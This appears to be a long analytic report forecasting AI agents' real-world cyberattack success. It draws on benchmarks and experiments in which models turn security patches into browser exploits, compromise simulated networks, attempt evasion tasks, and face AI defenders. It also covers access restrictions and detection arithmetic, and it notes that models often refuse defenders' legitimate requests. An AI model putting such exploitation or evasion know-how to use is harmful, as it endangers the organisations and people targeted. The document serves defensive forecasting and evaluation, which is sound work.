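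Epoch AI tested whether an attacker could do this with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla publishes its source code, so a fix can be visible before the release that contains it. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to identify which changes concerned security. The model had up to 48 hours and only the information available on each version's release day.

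Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, it built a web page that copied a file from the visitor's computer without any click. Each success cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole project cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment.

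As in Heelan's experiment, six successes out of six are compatible with a true rate as low as 61%. The versions are probably not independent samples, because KIberblick lists three main releases and one small update to each. The effective sample size may be closer to three, which would lower that figure to 37%. All the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the result may already be out of date for the next version.

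Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, but they failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failure does show that an agent's success against one browser may not carry over to another, even with the same general method.

Faster releases reduce the exposure but may not eliminate it. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random time between two weekly releases and an attacker needs two days to write an exploit. On average, the attacker has a working exploit for 1.8 days before the update arrives. With a release every four weeks, the average is 12 days. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, even weekly releases leave an average of three days of exposure. Firefox and Chrome now release weekly, but some fixes wait for more than one release, and users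 then need time to install them.

Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to release them. Attackers then couldn't read a fix early, but they could still compare the old and new programs after the release. Mythos Preview's results on Windows show that an agent can make this comparison without the source code.

### Whether defenders can run out of flaws to fix

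If defenders could find and fix every usable flaw in a product, even a perfect agent would have nothing to exploit. But if new flaws keep turning up no matter how many they fix, better agents could keep finding ways in. Nobody has settled which is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between products.

A program can still contain many flaws after its maintainers have fixed everything one scan found. The main maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled software, is known as pancake. He had fixed everything that an OpenAI programme found early in 2026. In October, he signed up for Anthropic's free scanner and received 372 further reports, with no false positives that he could find. Radare2 has over a million lines of code and essentially one maintainer, so it may have far more flaws than a smaller or better-staffed project. Mythos Preview found a single low-severity flaw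 in curl, which suggests that some programs have far fewer left to find.

Firefox falls between these two cases. After the 271 fixes in April, OpenAI's model found 81 more flaws by November. The drop is only weak evidence that the supply of flaws is shrinking, because the two companies used different models and may have searched for different lengths of time. Firefox's programmers had also added new code in between.

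A better test would be to run two scanners on the same version before anyone fixes what either finds, and estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap, as with Mythos Preview's exploits on *ExploitBench*. If one scanner found 200 flaws and the other 150, with 120 in common, the estimated total would be about 250. With only 50 in common, it would be 600. Here too, the estimates would normally be too low. The radare2 scans don't allow such an estimate, because the maintainer had fixed the first set of flaws before the second scan began.

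Even a thorough search leaves some flaws in a product if programmers keep adding new ones. Suppose they add ten a month and defenders find and fix half of the remaining flaws each month. The number left after each month's fixes settles at ten. If defenders fixed 90% each month instead, the number would settle at about one. Better AI could therefore make flaws rare without eliminating them.

Bad patches slow the removal of flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models patch six serious flaws under many conditions. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code or changed how the program behaved, and their rate of complete fixes was low. If 30% of patches leave behind a flaw as useful to attackers as the original, defenders need about 1.4 patches for every flaw they remove. However, the flaws in the test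 were unusually complex, and the researchers think skilled engineers could get better results by supervising the models closely.

Logic errors may outlast other vulnerabilities, since neither memory-safe languages nor proofs of memory safety remove them. Anthropic compared four ways of using models to find logic errors, and the simplest methods worked best. This helps defenders, but it also means attackers don't need an elaborate harness to search for them.

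The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the number of discovered vulnerabilities to level off eventually, but only after a long time (Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). Defenders of a particular product may not have to wait that long, even if he is right about software in general. An attacker needs at least one usable flaw at every stage, so defenders can stop the attack by fixing every usable flaw at a single stage. Suppose that the number of usable flaws left in a browser's sandbox follows a Poisson distribution across releases. With an average of five, 99% of releases have at least one. With an average of one, 63% do, and with an average of 0.1, only 10% do. Then even a perfect agent that needed a sandbox escape would fail against about nine releases out of ten.

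The 13 escapes that Anthropic reported suggest that Chrome was not close to that point in October. Knowing the age of the code containing each new escape would help show whether Chrome is getting closer. If most new escapes are in old code that earlier models had already searched, later models may find still more there. If most are in code written since the last search, few escapes are left in the old code, and the number that remain will depend mainly on how carefully programmers write and check new code.

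## Allowing for missing information, tools and model access

OpenAI's *Safety overview* says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". An evaluator supplies both, but an attacker may have neither. Someone who knows only the web address of the museum's ticketing site can't read its code and has no copy to practise on. More compute can make up for some of these gaps but not others:

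| What test agents usually get | Attackers who may lack it | Can compute replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Those attacking commercial software or private websites | Partly, by analysing the compiled program or probing the site |
| The location of the flaw | Those looking for a zero-day | Partly, by searching for longer |
| A private copy of the target | Those attacking an online service or custom system | Only if they can build a close imitation |
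| Analysis tools | Few, because many good ones are free | Yes, by installing or writing them |
| Unlimited tries | Those who can practise only on a live system | No |
| A model without safeguards | Most people | No |

### Working without source code

In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents look for the same flaws with and without source code. Their benchmark, AnonVul, contains 132 real logic errors like the museum's missing check. The researchers removed names and other identifying details from each application and didn't tell the agents what the flaw was. Six agents each made one attempt per flaw with the source code and one without, with limits of 20 minutes and $5.

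The agents found the flaw in 18.1% of attempts with source code and 11.1% without it. Every agent did better with the code, but some gained much more than others. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 11.4% to 25.0%, while Opus 4.8's rose from 19.7% to 26.5%. Together, all the agents found 58 of the flaws with the code and 41 without it.

Raising the time and spending limits did little to help agents find the hardest flaws. Yang and colleagues retested ten flaws that no agent had found, adding two newer OpenAI models and allowing 60 minutes and $50 per attempt. Safeguards blocked 21 of the 160 attempts. Of the other 139, eight succeeded, on three different flaws. Only three of those eight needed more than the original limits.

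The most common reason for failure in the main test, at 35%, was that the agent did not work out which rule the application was supposed to enforce. In one program, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects but missed the target flaw, which let a user with read-only access obtain an unpublished release. Reading more code may not help an agent find such a flaw if nobody wrote the rule down.

Real attackers usually know the name of the software they are attacking, and knowing it can help more than having the source code. On 20 of the flaws, restoring product names and version numbers raised the success rate from 21.3% to 40.8%. In 31% of the attempts with names restored, the agent drew on knowledge of the specific software, often including its past flaws. AnonVul's main scores therefore probably understate the danger to well-known products and are a better guide for custom software such as the museum's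 site. The gain from names may be smaller for zero-days, because all of AnonVul's flaws were already public and some models may have learned about them in training.

An attacker with a compiled copy of a program can recover much of what the source code would show. In *CyberBinGym*, where agents get only the compiled vulnerable and patched versions of a program, Codex with GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 88% of 100 tasks and exploited it in 20%. Claude Code with Opus 5 triggered it in 85% and exploited it in 6%. The agents could evidently find most of the flaws without source code, but the paper includes no runs with source code for comparison, so it is unclear how much its absence lowered these scores.

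### Removing the patch, the description or the extra tries

When *CyberBinGym* removed the patched version from 20 tasks, Codex triggered 11 flaws instead of 18 and exploited 2 instead of 5. With so few exploits, a gap of three would appear by chance about one time in five even if the patch had no effect.

In the same paper, Codex also made three attempts at each of 20 tasks. On average, it triggered 68.3% of the flaws and exploited 11.7% per attempt. If these were the same 20 tasks with the patched version available, the run that triggered 18 flaws and exploited 5 was unusually good, and the patch helped less than the comparison suggests.

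Giving the agents a written description of the flaw made no clear difference. Codex exploited the flaw in 12 of 50 tasks without a description and in 10 with one. Kimi K3 exploited none without a description and one with it. But the agents already had the patched version to guide them, and a description would probably help more if they had only the vulnerable program.

| What the agents lost | Test | Success with it | Success without it |
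|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Yang and colleagues, finding flaws | 18.1% | 11.1% |
| The software's name | Yang and colleagues, finding flaws | 40.8% | 21.3% |
| The patched version | *CyberBinGym*, exploiting flaws | 25% | 10% |
| A description of the flaw | *CyberBinGym*, exploiting flaws | 20% | 24% |
| Second and third tries | *CyberBinGym*, exploiting flaws | 25% | 11.7% |

Extra tries more than doubled the share of tasks that Codex exploited. The reported averages imply that for three of the five exploited tasks, only one of the three attempts succeeded, so Codex would probably have exploited more tasks with further tries.

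A forecaster should not multiply these reductions together, because one kind of information can often replace another. For example, an agent that can compare a program with its patched version has less need for a description. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) designed *BountyBench* to measure such effects. It tests agents on 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards, giving them anything from no information about the flaw to full details. When told the specific flaw, the agents of May 2025 exploited between 32.5% and 67.5% of the flaws. Repeating the test with current agents at every level of information would show whether stronger models depend less on what they are told.

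### Attacking only a live target

Agents score much lower when they get only a running application, with no code or hints. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated on 25 November 2026, ranks models on 100 web applications under these conditions. To solve one, an agent has to complete a chain of four steps and prove each step. It gets a second attempt if the first fails.

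Claude Opus 5 solved the most applications, with 22. Grok 4.6 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each solved 21. Opus 5 proved 178 of the 400 steps, 88 of them in applications it solved. It averaged just over one step on the other 78 applications, so it often made a start but rarely got far.

The site identifies its operator only by an account on X, @mdp_sec. It offers similar applications for training AI models, so the operator may benefit if current models do badly. The test applications are private, which keeps the answers out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking that all 100 are solvable.

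The top score probably understates what the best models can do. BB Arena left 11 of its 31 configurations out of the ranking because safety refusals stopped them in more than ten applications, and the ranking includes no version of Mythos or Astra. Most of the ranked models also averaged 25 minutes or less per application, while attackers could run an agent for days. BB Arena did not repeat its test with source code or hints, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from missing information.

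### What compute can and cannot replace

Missing tools are the easiest gap to fill. In one *CyberBinGym* run, an agent installed a debugger it had not been given, although the run still failed. Other gaps take longer to fill. In another run, Codex spent 8 of its 30 minutes on a single command that translated the two compiled programs into a more readable form.

Agents can also compensate for missing information by reasoning for longer. With reasoning turned off, Codex triggered 6 of 20 flaws and exploited none, at an average cost of $2.33 per task. With maximum reasoning, it triggered 18 and exploited 5, at $31.42 per task. Some of the difference came from mistakes in using tools, but the result suggests that spending more on reasoning can partly make up for a lack of source code.

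Compute can't connect an agent to a computer it has no way to reach, or supply a copy of software that runs only on its owner's servers. An attacker can sometimes build an imitation, as Epoch AI did when it set up a realistic environment for its Firefox tests, but Epoch AI could download Firefox. Someone imitating a bank's internal system has to guess how it works.

These limits can keep the overall success rate well below 100% even if agents become almost perfect in private practice. Suppose that an attacker can copy the software of 70% of potential targets and eventually succeeds against 99% of those. For the other 30%, the attacker gets one try with a 12% chance of success. The overall success rate is about 73%, and unlimited extra practice on the copies would raise it by less than one percentage point. (The shares are invented. A real forecast would need to estimate how many targets an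 attacker could reach and copy.)

### Access to the most capable models

An attacker also needs a model that won't refuse the task. Most of the highest scores come from models with their safeguards off. *CyberBinGym* tested such models through developers' trusted-access programmes, and UK AISI and CAISI disabled the safeguards on the American models they tested in July.

Ordinary users get much less help. Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench* in testing, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version blocks the creation of exploits. In Yang and colleagues' own test, safeguards stopped all 20 attempts with Astra. The same safeguards can obstruct legitimate work. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models.

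OpenAI's answer is a programme called Daybreak, which gives approved people and organisations fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers:

- Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as finding flaws, reviewing code and checking patches.
- Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security, for authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing.

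OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires them to make legal commitments. Since September it has also required individual users to have a hardware security key, a physical device that protects their accounts.

To compare the tiers, OpenAI measured how often models complied with requests for help with advanced attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of requests with its public safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, complied with 95.0%. These compliance rates provide little evidence of whether the models' exploits worked.

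Refusal rates also depend heavily on the kind of request, so a model that refuses 98% of one set may not refuse 98% of another. With Blue access, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on *ExploitBench* under the standard limit of 300 turns, so it can't have refused most of those tasks.

In November, OpenAI announced a successor, which Riley (2026) describes as an Astra model in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained it to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. OpenAI reported using this model to write 948 exploits for the Linux kernel. That result is evidence of what approved users could do, but a poor guide to what an anonymous attacker could do with OpenAI's public models.

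If safeguards block a user's requests, a larger token budget doesn't help. Separate forecasts therefore make sense for people with full access, such as developers' own staff and approved testers, and for everyone else. The second forecast depends mainly on how good open-weight models are, because their developers cannot monitor users, close accounts or withdraw a model after releasing it.

### How long restricted access delays attackers

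AISI estimates that the best open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. The newer estimate comes mainly from GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used fewer networks. It also says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it didn't optimise its set-up for them.

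AISI earlier estimated that time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the best open-weight model can complete tasks about 36% to 55% as long as the best closed model can. Open-weight models' lower prices partly make up for this gap. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

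The 4-to-7-month estimate may not hold for the large jump in ability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July was an early test. On *ExploitBench*, Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on 0 of 41 flaws, while the strongest American models averaged 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, with credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall and the leading American models scored 76.2%. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%.

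Safeguards do not explain Kimi K3's zero on *ExploitBench*, because the two institutes found that they did not stop it from attempting exploits. Kimi K3 also failed in *CyberBinGym*'s main test, where it triggered the flaw in 64 of 100 tasks but exploited none, while Codex exploited 20. With no successes in 100 tasks, its true success rate on such tasks is probably below 3%.

But a score of zero cannot show how many months behind Kimi K3 was. GPT-5.5, released only three months before Kimi K3, also failed to achieve code execution on any *ExploitBench* flaw with the plain harness. Mythos Preview, released in the same month as GPT-5.5, achieved it on 18. Kimi K3 was therefore more than three months behind the best closed model at writing complete exploits, which is consistent with AISI's 4 to 7 months but also with a much longer lag.

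TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights under a licence that lets people use and modify them. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Most attackers would have to rent specialised hardware or pay a hosting company, which might monitor what they do.

Later results suggest that open-weight models are catching up on at least some tasks. GLM 5.3 exploited six Firefox versions in Epoch AI's tests that autumn, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished one application behind the leader in BB Arena's ranking. DeepSeek's total cost was $33, compared with $923 for Opus 5. Neither result shows how far open-weight models lag behind the strongest closed models, because Epoch AI's experiment did not compare the two groups and BB Arena's ranking omits the strongest closed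 models.

A more direct measure would be when an open-weight model first matches Mythos Preview's 18 successes on *ExploitBench*, using the same harness and limits. A seven-month lag would put that date in November 2026. If open-weight models stay about that far behind the frontier, restricted access will delay most attackers from reaching a given success rate by roughly half a year. That gives defenders time to fix flaws but does not lower the rate that attackers eventually reach.

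## Allowing for detection and response

Few tests so far have included a defender who could notice a failed attempt and shut the agent out. Forecasters who apply the scores from these tests to defended organisations have to estimate how often a failed attempt would end the attack.

### How detection limits repeated attempts

Suppose that an agent has the same chance of success, *p*, on every attempt, and that each failure has a chance *d* of getting it shut out for good. An attempt can then end in three ways:

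- The agent succeeds, with probability *p*.
- The agent fails and defenders shut it out, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*.
- The agent fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and can try again.

Let *S* be the chance that the agent ever succeeds. After an unnoticed failure, this chance is the same as at the start, so *S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*. Solving for *S* gives *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

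When *p* is 10% and *d* is 20%, *S* is 36%. Out of 100 attempts, about 10 succeed, 18 get the agent shut out, and 72 fail but leave it free to try again. The agent therefore succeeds in 10 of the 28 attempts that end in either success or a shutout.

Allowing more attempts soon stops helping, because the average attack ends after 3.6 attempts. An attacker allowed ten attempts has a 34% chance of success, and removing the limit would add less than two percentage points.

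| Success rate per attempt | *d* = 1% | *d* = 5% | *d* = 20% | *d* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% | 18% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 83% | 67% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 98% | 95% |

Detection most hinders agents that fail often. If defenders catch 20% of failures, an agent needs a success rate of about 95% per attempt to have a 99% chance of eventually succeeding. An agent that rarely fails gives defenders few failures to catch, so detection that relies on failed attempts becomes less useful as models improve.

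Defenders can also notice actions that work, such as an administrator's account logging in from an unfamiliar computer. Suppose they stop a share *c* of all attempts before the attacker gains anything, whether or not the attempt would have worked. The chance of ever succeeding becomes *p*(1 − *c*) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*). If *c* is 20%, this chance is 29% for an agent whose attempts would otherwise work one time in ten and 80% for an agent that never makes a mistake. Better models can't exceed 80% unless they also become harder to notice.

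A break-in usually takes many steps, and the risk of being caught adds up across them. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the agent can retry after a failure, but each failure has a 20% chance of getting it shut out. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts completes each step 98% of the time and the whole attack 80% of the time. An agent that succeeds on 50% of attempts completes the whole attack only 16% of the time, though either agent would eventually finish if nobody were watching.

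### How often defenders would catch an agent

A failure ends an attack only if it triggers an alert, someone takes the alert seriously, and the response shuts the attacker out in time. If a failure triggers an alert 80% of the time and each of the other two steps happens half the time, *d* is 20%. A company can have excellent detection software and still have a low *d* if nobody reads the alerts.

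Many security teams have more alerts than they can read. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and 94.1% of them were noise. Without hiring, a team that could check every such alert in February could have checked only about one in eight by June. These are a vendor's figures, and AI-related alerts are only part of a team's work, so the effect on *d* is probably smaller. But an intruding agent may be harder to spot in a company whose own staff use agents.

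Models don't yet seem to be as good at hiding as at breaking in. Astra averaged only 52% on the evasion tasks in Irregular's Atomic collection and 100% on the others, so the two challenges it never solved, out of 22, must both be evasion tasks. These scores can't be converted into a value of *d*, though, because a model that fails an evasion test in a laboratory might still go unnoticed by a busy team.

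The formula also assumes that a caught attacker never comes back. If the attacker can start again from new computers and accounts, with the same 36% chance each time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of five campaigns succeeds. Defenders can prevent this only if they learn enough from the first campaign to close the route it used, so a forecaster estimating *d* should count only the detections that lead them to close it.

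### Rehearsing and choosing among targets

Suppose the agent works on a private copy of the museum's ticketing software until its exploit succeeds there every time, and there is a 90% chance that the museum's installation matches the copy in the relevant ways. The agent then has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first live attempt, so *d* hardly matters.

The remaining 10% is harder to remove than it looks from the table, which is calculated as if every new attempt had a fresh chance of working. An exploit that fails because the museum uses different settings will keep failing. The agent would have to find out what is different by investigating the live system, which risks detection again.

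An attacker who doesn't mind which organisation gets breached can improve the odds by trying many. With a 36% chance of success against each of ten independent targets, the chance of breaching at least one is 99%, even though most of the attacks will probably fail. Trying other targets doesn't help a spy who wants one particular company's research, who still has only a 36% chance.

Defenders can remove much of this advantage by warning each other. Suppose the agent makes one attempt at each target in turn, and the first defender to catch it alerts all the others, who then block the attack. With ten targets, the chance of breaching anyone before the warning goes out is 34%, and adding more targets could raise it to 36% at most. The calculation is the same as for repeated attempts at a single target. In practice, warnings travel slowly and some organisations ignore them, so the chance for ten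 targets would be between 34% and 99%.

### AISI's Zero Energy range

The strongest test of AI agents against a well-designed network is Zero Energy, a cyber range whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026. Unlike The Last Ones, it has defensive tooling, but neither range has anyone to respond to attacks.

The range simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. According to Zorz, the network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include:

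- a single sign-on system for staff
- a dedicated computer for the most sensitive administrative work
- signed or encrypted internal traffic
- software on each computer that automatically looks for attacks.

The designers of earlier AISI ranges planted a weak route for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether models can find and exploit a route when nobody has planted one. This removes a common weakness of hacking tests, which is that a planted route guarantees a way in that a real network may not have.

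Each agent started on a computer connected to the network, but the agent had no login details for the network. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network by recovering the protected form of the chief administrator's password. It received no further guidance and had no internet access.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
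|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, so the 50 million limit AISI used for its shorter cyber tasks would have made at least half of its successful runs fail. AISI commented in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

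The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work like this in its ranges before. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive as saying the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical.

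For the forecast, this is good evidence that careful network design alone no longer stops the best models. It is much weaker evidence that they would succeed against a careful company, because the test differed from a real attack in several ways:

| Condition in the test | Probable effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| No person or AI system responded to alerts | Raised it |
| One group of Windows protections was off | Raised it |
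| The computers lacked patches issued since September | Raised it |
| A router error gave the agents extra access | Raised it |
| The model's safeguards were off | Raised it, compared with public use |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear |
| The agents had no human help and no internet access | Lowered it |

The missing Windows protections include Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets in a computer's memory. AISI turned them off because they didn't work well on the simulated computers. The agents' goal was to obtain a login secret, so the protections might have stopped some of the 23 successful runs, but it is unclear how many.

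AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so the network was more than two months behind on patches. That would be a serious lapse at a company that follows good practice, though many companies take at least that long to patch.

The router error probably matters more. It let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers that face the outside world, as the range intended. AISI says the agents effectively started with a foothold, so the 12 successes in 12 runs only show how they perform from that point. If an agent could get such a foothold at only half of all companies, its overall success rate would be at most 50%, even if it never failed afterwards. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

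The mistake is arguably realistic, since real networks also have accidental errors, but one network is little evidence of how often others have a mistake as useful. All 23 successes were on that network, and the sample is so small that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be about 78% even there.

The simplicity of the network could have helped or hindered the agents. Most companies rely on cloud services for logins and security, employ people who can be deceived, and keep neglected old systems. These add ways for an attacker to get in, but also give an agent more to search.

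AISI considers its results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do, because a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. Even so, given the caveats above, the models' success rate against a defended company may be lower than in the test.

The absence of responders affects the result most for slow attacks. Suppose that a security team had a 5% chance in each hour of noticing an intruder and removing it. An attack that took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would escape removal 45% of the time, but one that took GPT-6 Astra's median time would escape only 11% of the time. Both models had a perfect score on completed runs, yet one would be about four times as likely as the other to finish against this team. At the speed of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, the figure would be 76%. (The 5% is invented, and an agent trying to stay hidden would probably work more slowly.)

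### Tests with AI defenders

A few experiments have included opponents that respond. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents simultaneously attack and defend two professional training ranges. One range imitated a company's network and the other a military network.

Claude Opus 4.6 controlled every attacker. The researchers told it to imitate one of five well-known state-backed hacking groups, and they used two different models as defenders, so each range had ten runs. The defender began half an hour before the attacker and used that time to change passwords, tighten settings and add firewall rules. It then watched the logs and could block addresses, lock accounts or isolate services. The whole session lasted about six hours.

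The researchers counted an attack as a compromise if the attacker gained network-wide control or spread to at least three computers. All ten attacks on the company range met this definition, compromising 2 to 12 computers each. All ten on the military range ended with the attacker contained or in a stalemate.

This split is too clean to be plausibly due to chance, and the attackers' time limit probably explains it better than the defenders do. The same two models defended both ranges, losing every time on the company range and never on the military one. In the team's earlier experiments with no defender, attackers needed about 4 hours to take over a company range completely and about 48 cumulative hours for a military one. The attackers in the new study had about five and a half hours, so they would probably have failed on the military range even if nobody had defended it.

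Balassone and colleagues argue that longer sessions would not have changed the outcome, because the attackers on the military range had run out of workable routes and were repeating the same scans well before the end. They may be right, especially if the defender had closed a route that attackers used in the earlier tests. But agents often get stuck like this and recover later or on a fresh start, and the earlier attackers eventually got through. To show that the defender made any difference, the researchers would need to repeat the military runs without it for the same length of time.

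The company range shows that active defence can fail completely. In eight of the ten runs, attackers took over the software the defender was using to manage the company's computers and used it to control them. Such software lets a defender act quickly across a whole network, and it gives the same power to an attacker who takes it over.

These results also come from only twenty runs on two networks, so they are much better evidence about those networks than about companies or armed forces in general. Opus 4.6 is ten months old and much weaker than Astra. Most of the researchers work for a security company that makes one of the two defending models.

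The team's previous study gives a better idea of how much a defender can help, because it compared defended ranges with undefended ones. AI defenders cut attackers' success rates by 0% to 55%. For an attacker that succeeds on 10% of attempts and would always get in eventually if there were no defender, a 55% reduction corresponds to a *d* of about 14%. So the most effective defenders may have shut out attackers after roughly one failure in seven, and the least effective after almost none. *Cybersecurity AI* also found the two sides fairly evenly matched in its contest, but with even older models.

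Nobody has published a comparable test of the strongest current models against a skilled human team. Adding such a team to Zero Energy would be an efficient way to run one, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds so reliably there without opposition. If the team could stop even half of the attacks, the chance of 12 new runs all succeeding would be about one in 4,000. Running the model would account for around $2,000 of the cost. The team should not know when the attacks will come, because people notice more when they are expecting an attack than on an ordinary working day.

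### Whether defenders can automate their response

Human teams may be too slow against agents that work day and night, so the outcome depends heavily on whether defenders can let AI respond for them. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers do. Martin reports that Chismon began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones.

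Chismon gave three related reasons. It is easy to check whether an attacker's agent has succeeded, because the exploit either works or doesn't, while a defender often has no clear sign that an action has made the organisation safer. Defenders also work on systems that people are using. A failed exploit usually does the attacker little harm, but a faulty patch can cut off remote access for a whole company, and a badly chosen firewall rule can stop part of the business. Because these mistakes can do as much harm as an attack, a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

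Responding to false alarms could be expensive. If 94.1% of AI-related alerts are noise and 5.8% are genuine risks, a system that acted on every alert would take about 16 wrong actions for each right one. If each action makes an employee log in again, at a cost of perhaps $5, the 16 mistakes cost $80. If each action takes the museum's ticket office offline for an afternoon, at a cost of $20,000, they cost $320,000, which may be more than the damage the attack would have caused.

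One reply, based on the same arithmetic, is that defenders can first automate actions that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. Chismon himself recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. The NCSC has published a framework for judging other uses by how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the result is and how easily someone can reverse it. Forcing a user to log in again does well on all five criteria, so a company could let an AI agent do it without human approval.

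Some defensive work also has a clear test of success. A defender with a working exploit for a flaw can check whether a patch stops that exploit, and can do so on a copy of the system before patching the real one. Attackers can also rehearse on a copy, but the defender's copy is usually much more accurate. The defender's check is still less complete than the attacker's, because a patch can stop one exploit and leave another route open, or break something the test doesn't cover.

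Companies are already selling automation of this kind. In November, Microsoft's *The patch window is closing. Put time back on the defender’s side* introduced Azure Adaptive Virtual Patching, which it describes as autonomous defence. Virtual patching generally means blocking traffic that would exploit a known flaw while the system's owner prepares and tests the real patch. An operator can remove such a block in moments, which makes it a good candidate for automation under the NCSC's criteria. However, it does not protect against flaws that only the attacker has discovered. Microsoft also has an interest in promoting the service.

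The British government's Cyber Shield project aims to have AI agents find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical national infrastructure. AISI expects AI to bring "game-changing improvements in defence". Chismon is less optimistic about the near term. He thinks the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough is unsolved, and says organisations should keep improving their security in traditional ways rather than wait. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

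How much defenders gain from automation depends on how good the attackers already are. If faster responses raised *d* from 5% to 20%, the overall chance of success would fall from 69% to 36% for an agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts, but only from 99.4% to 98% for one that succeeds on 90%. Against agents that good, defenders would need to detect successful intrusions, which means picking out an intruder whose activity looks like an administrator's ordinary work.

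## Comparing the forecast with events outside the laboratory

If agents did as well in real attacks as they do in tests, four changes should follow:

1. Attackers would exploit more flaws.
2. They would exploit each flaw sooner after learning of it.
3. Attacks would cost less.
4. People with less skill would carry out attacks that used to need an expert.

The evidence supports the first prediction fairly well and the other three more weakly. None of it directly measures how often attacks succeed.

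### More exploited flaws

Security companies usually count known flaws by CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), entries in a public catalogue that numbers each flaw. By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 for the year, according to the German news report *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) also reported that month that the total had reached six figures. Another count put it at 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher said that searches with AI had found most of the flaws.

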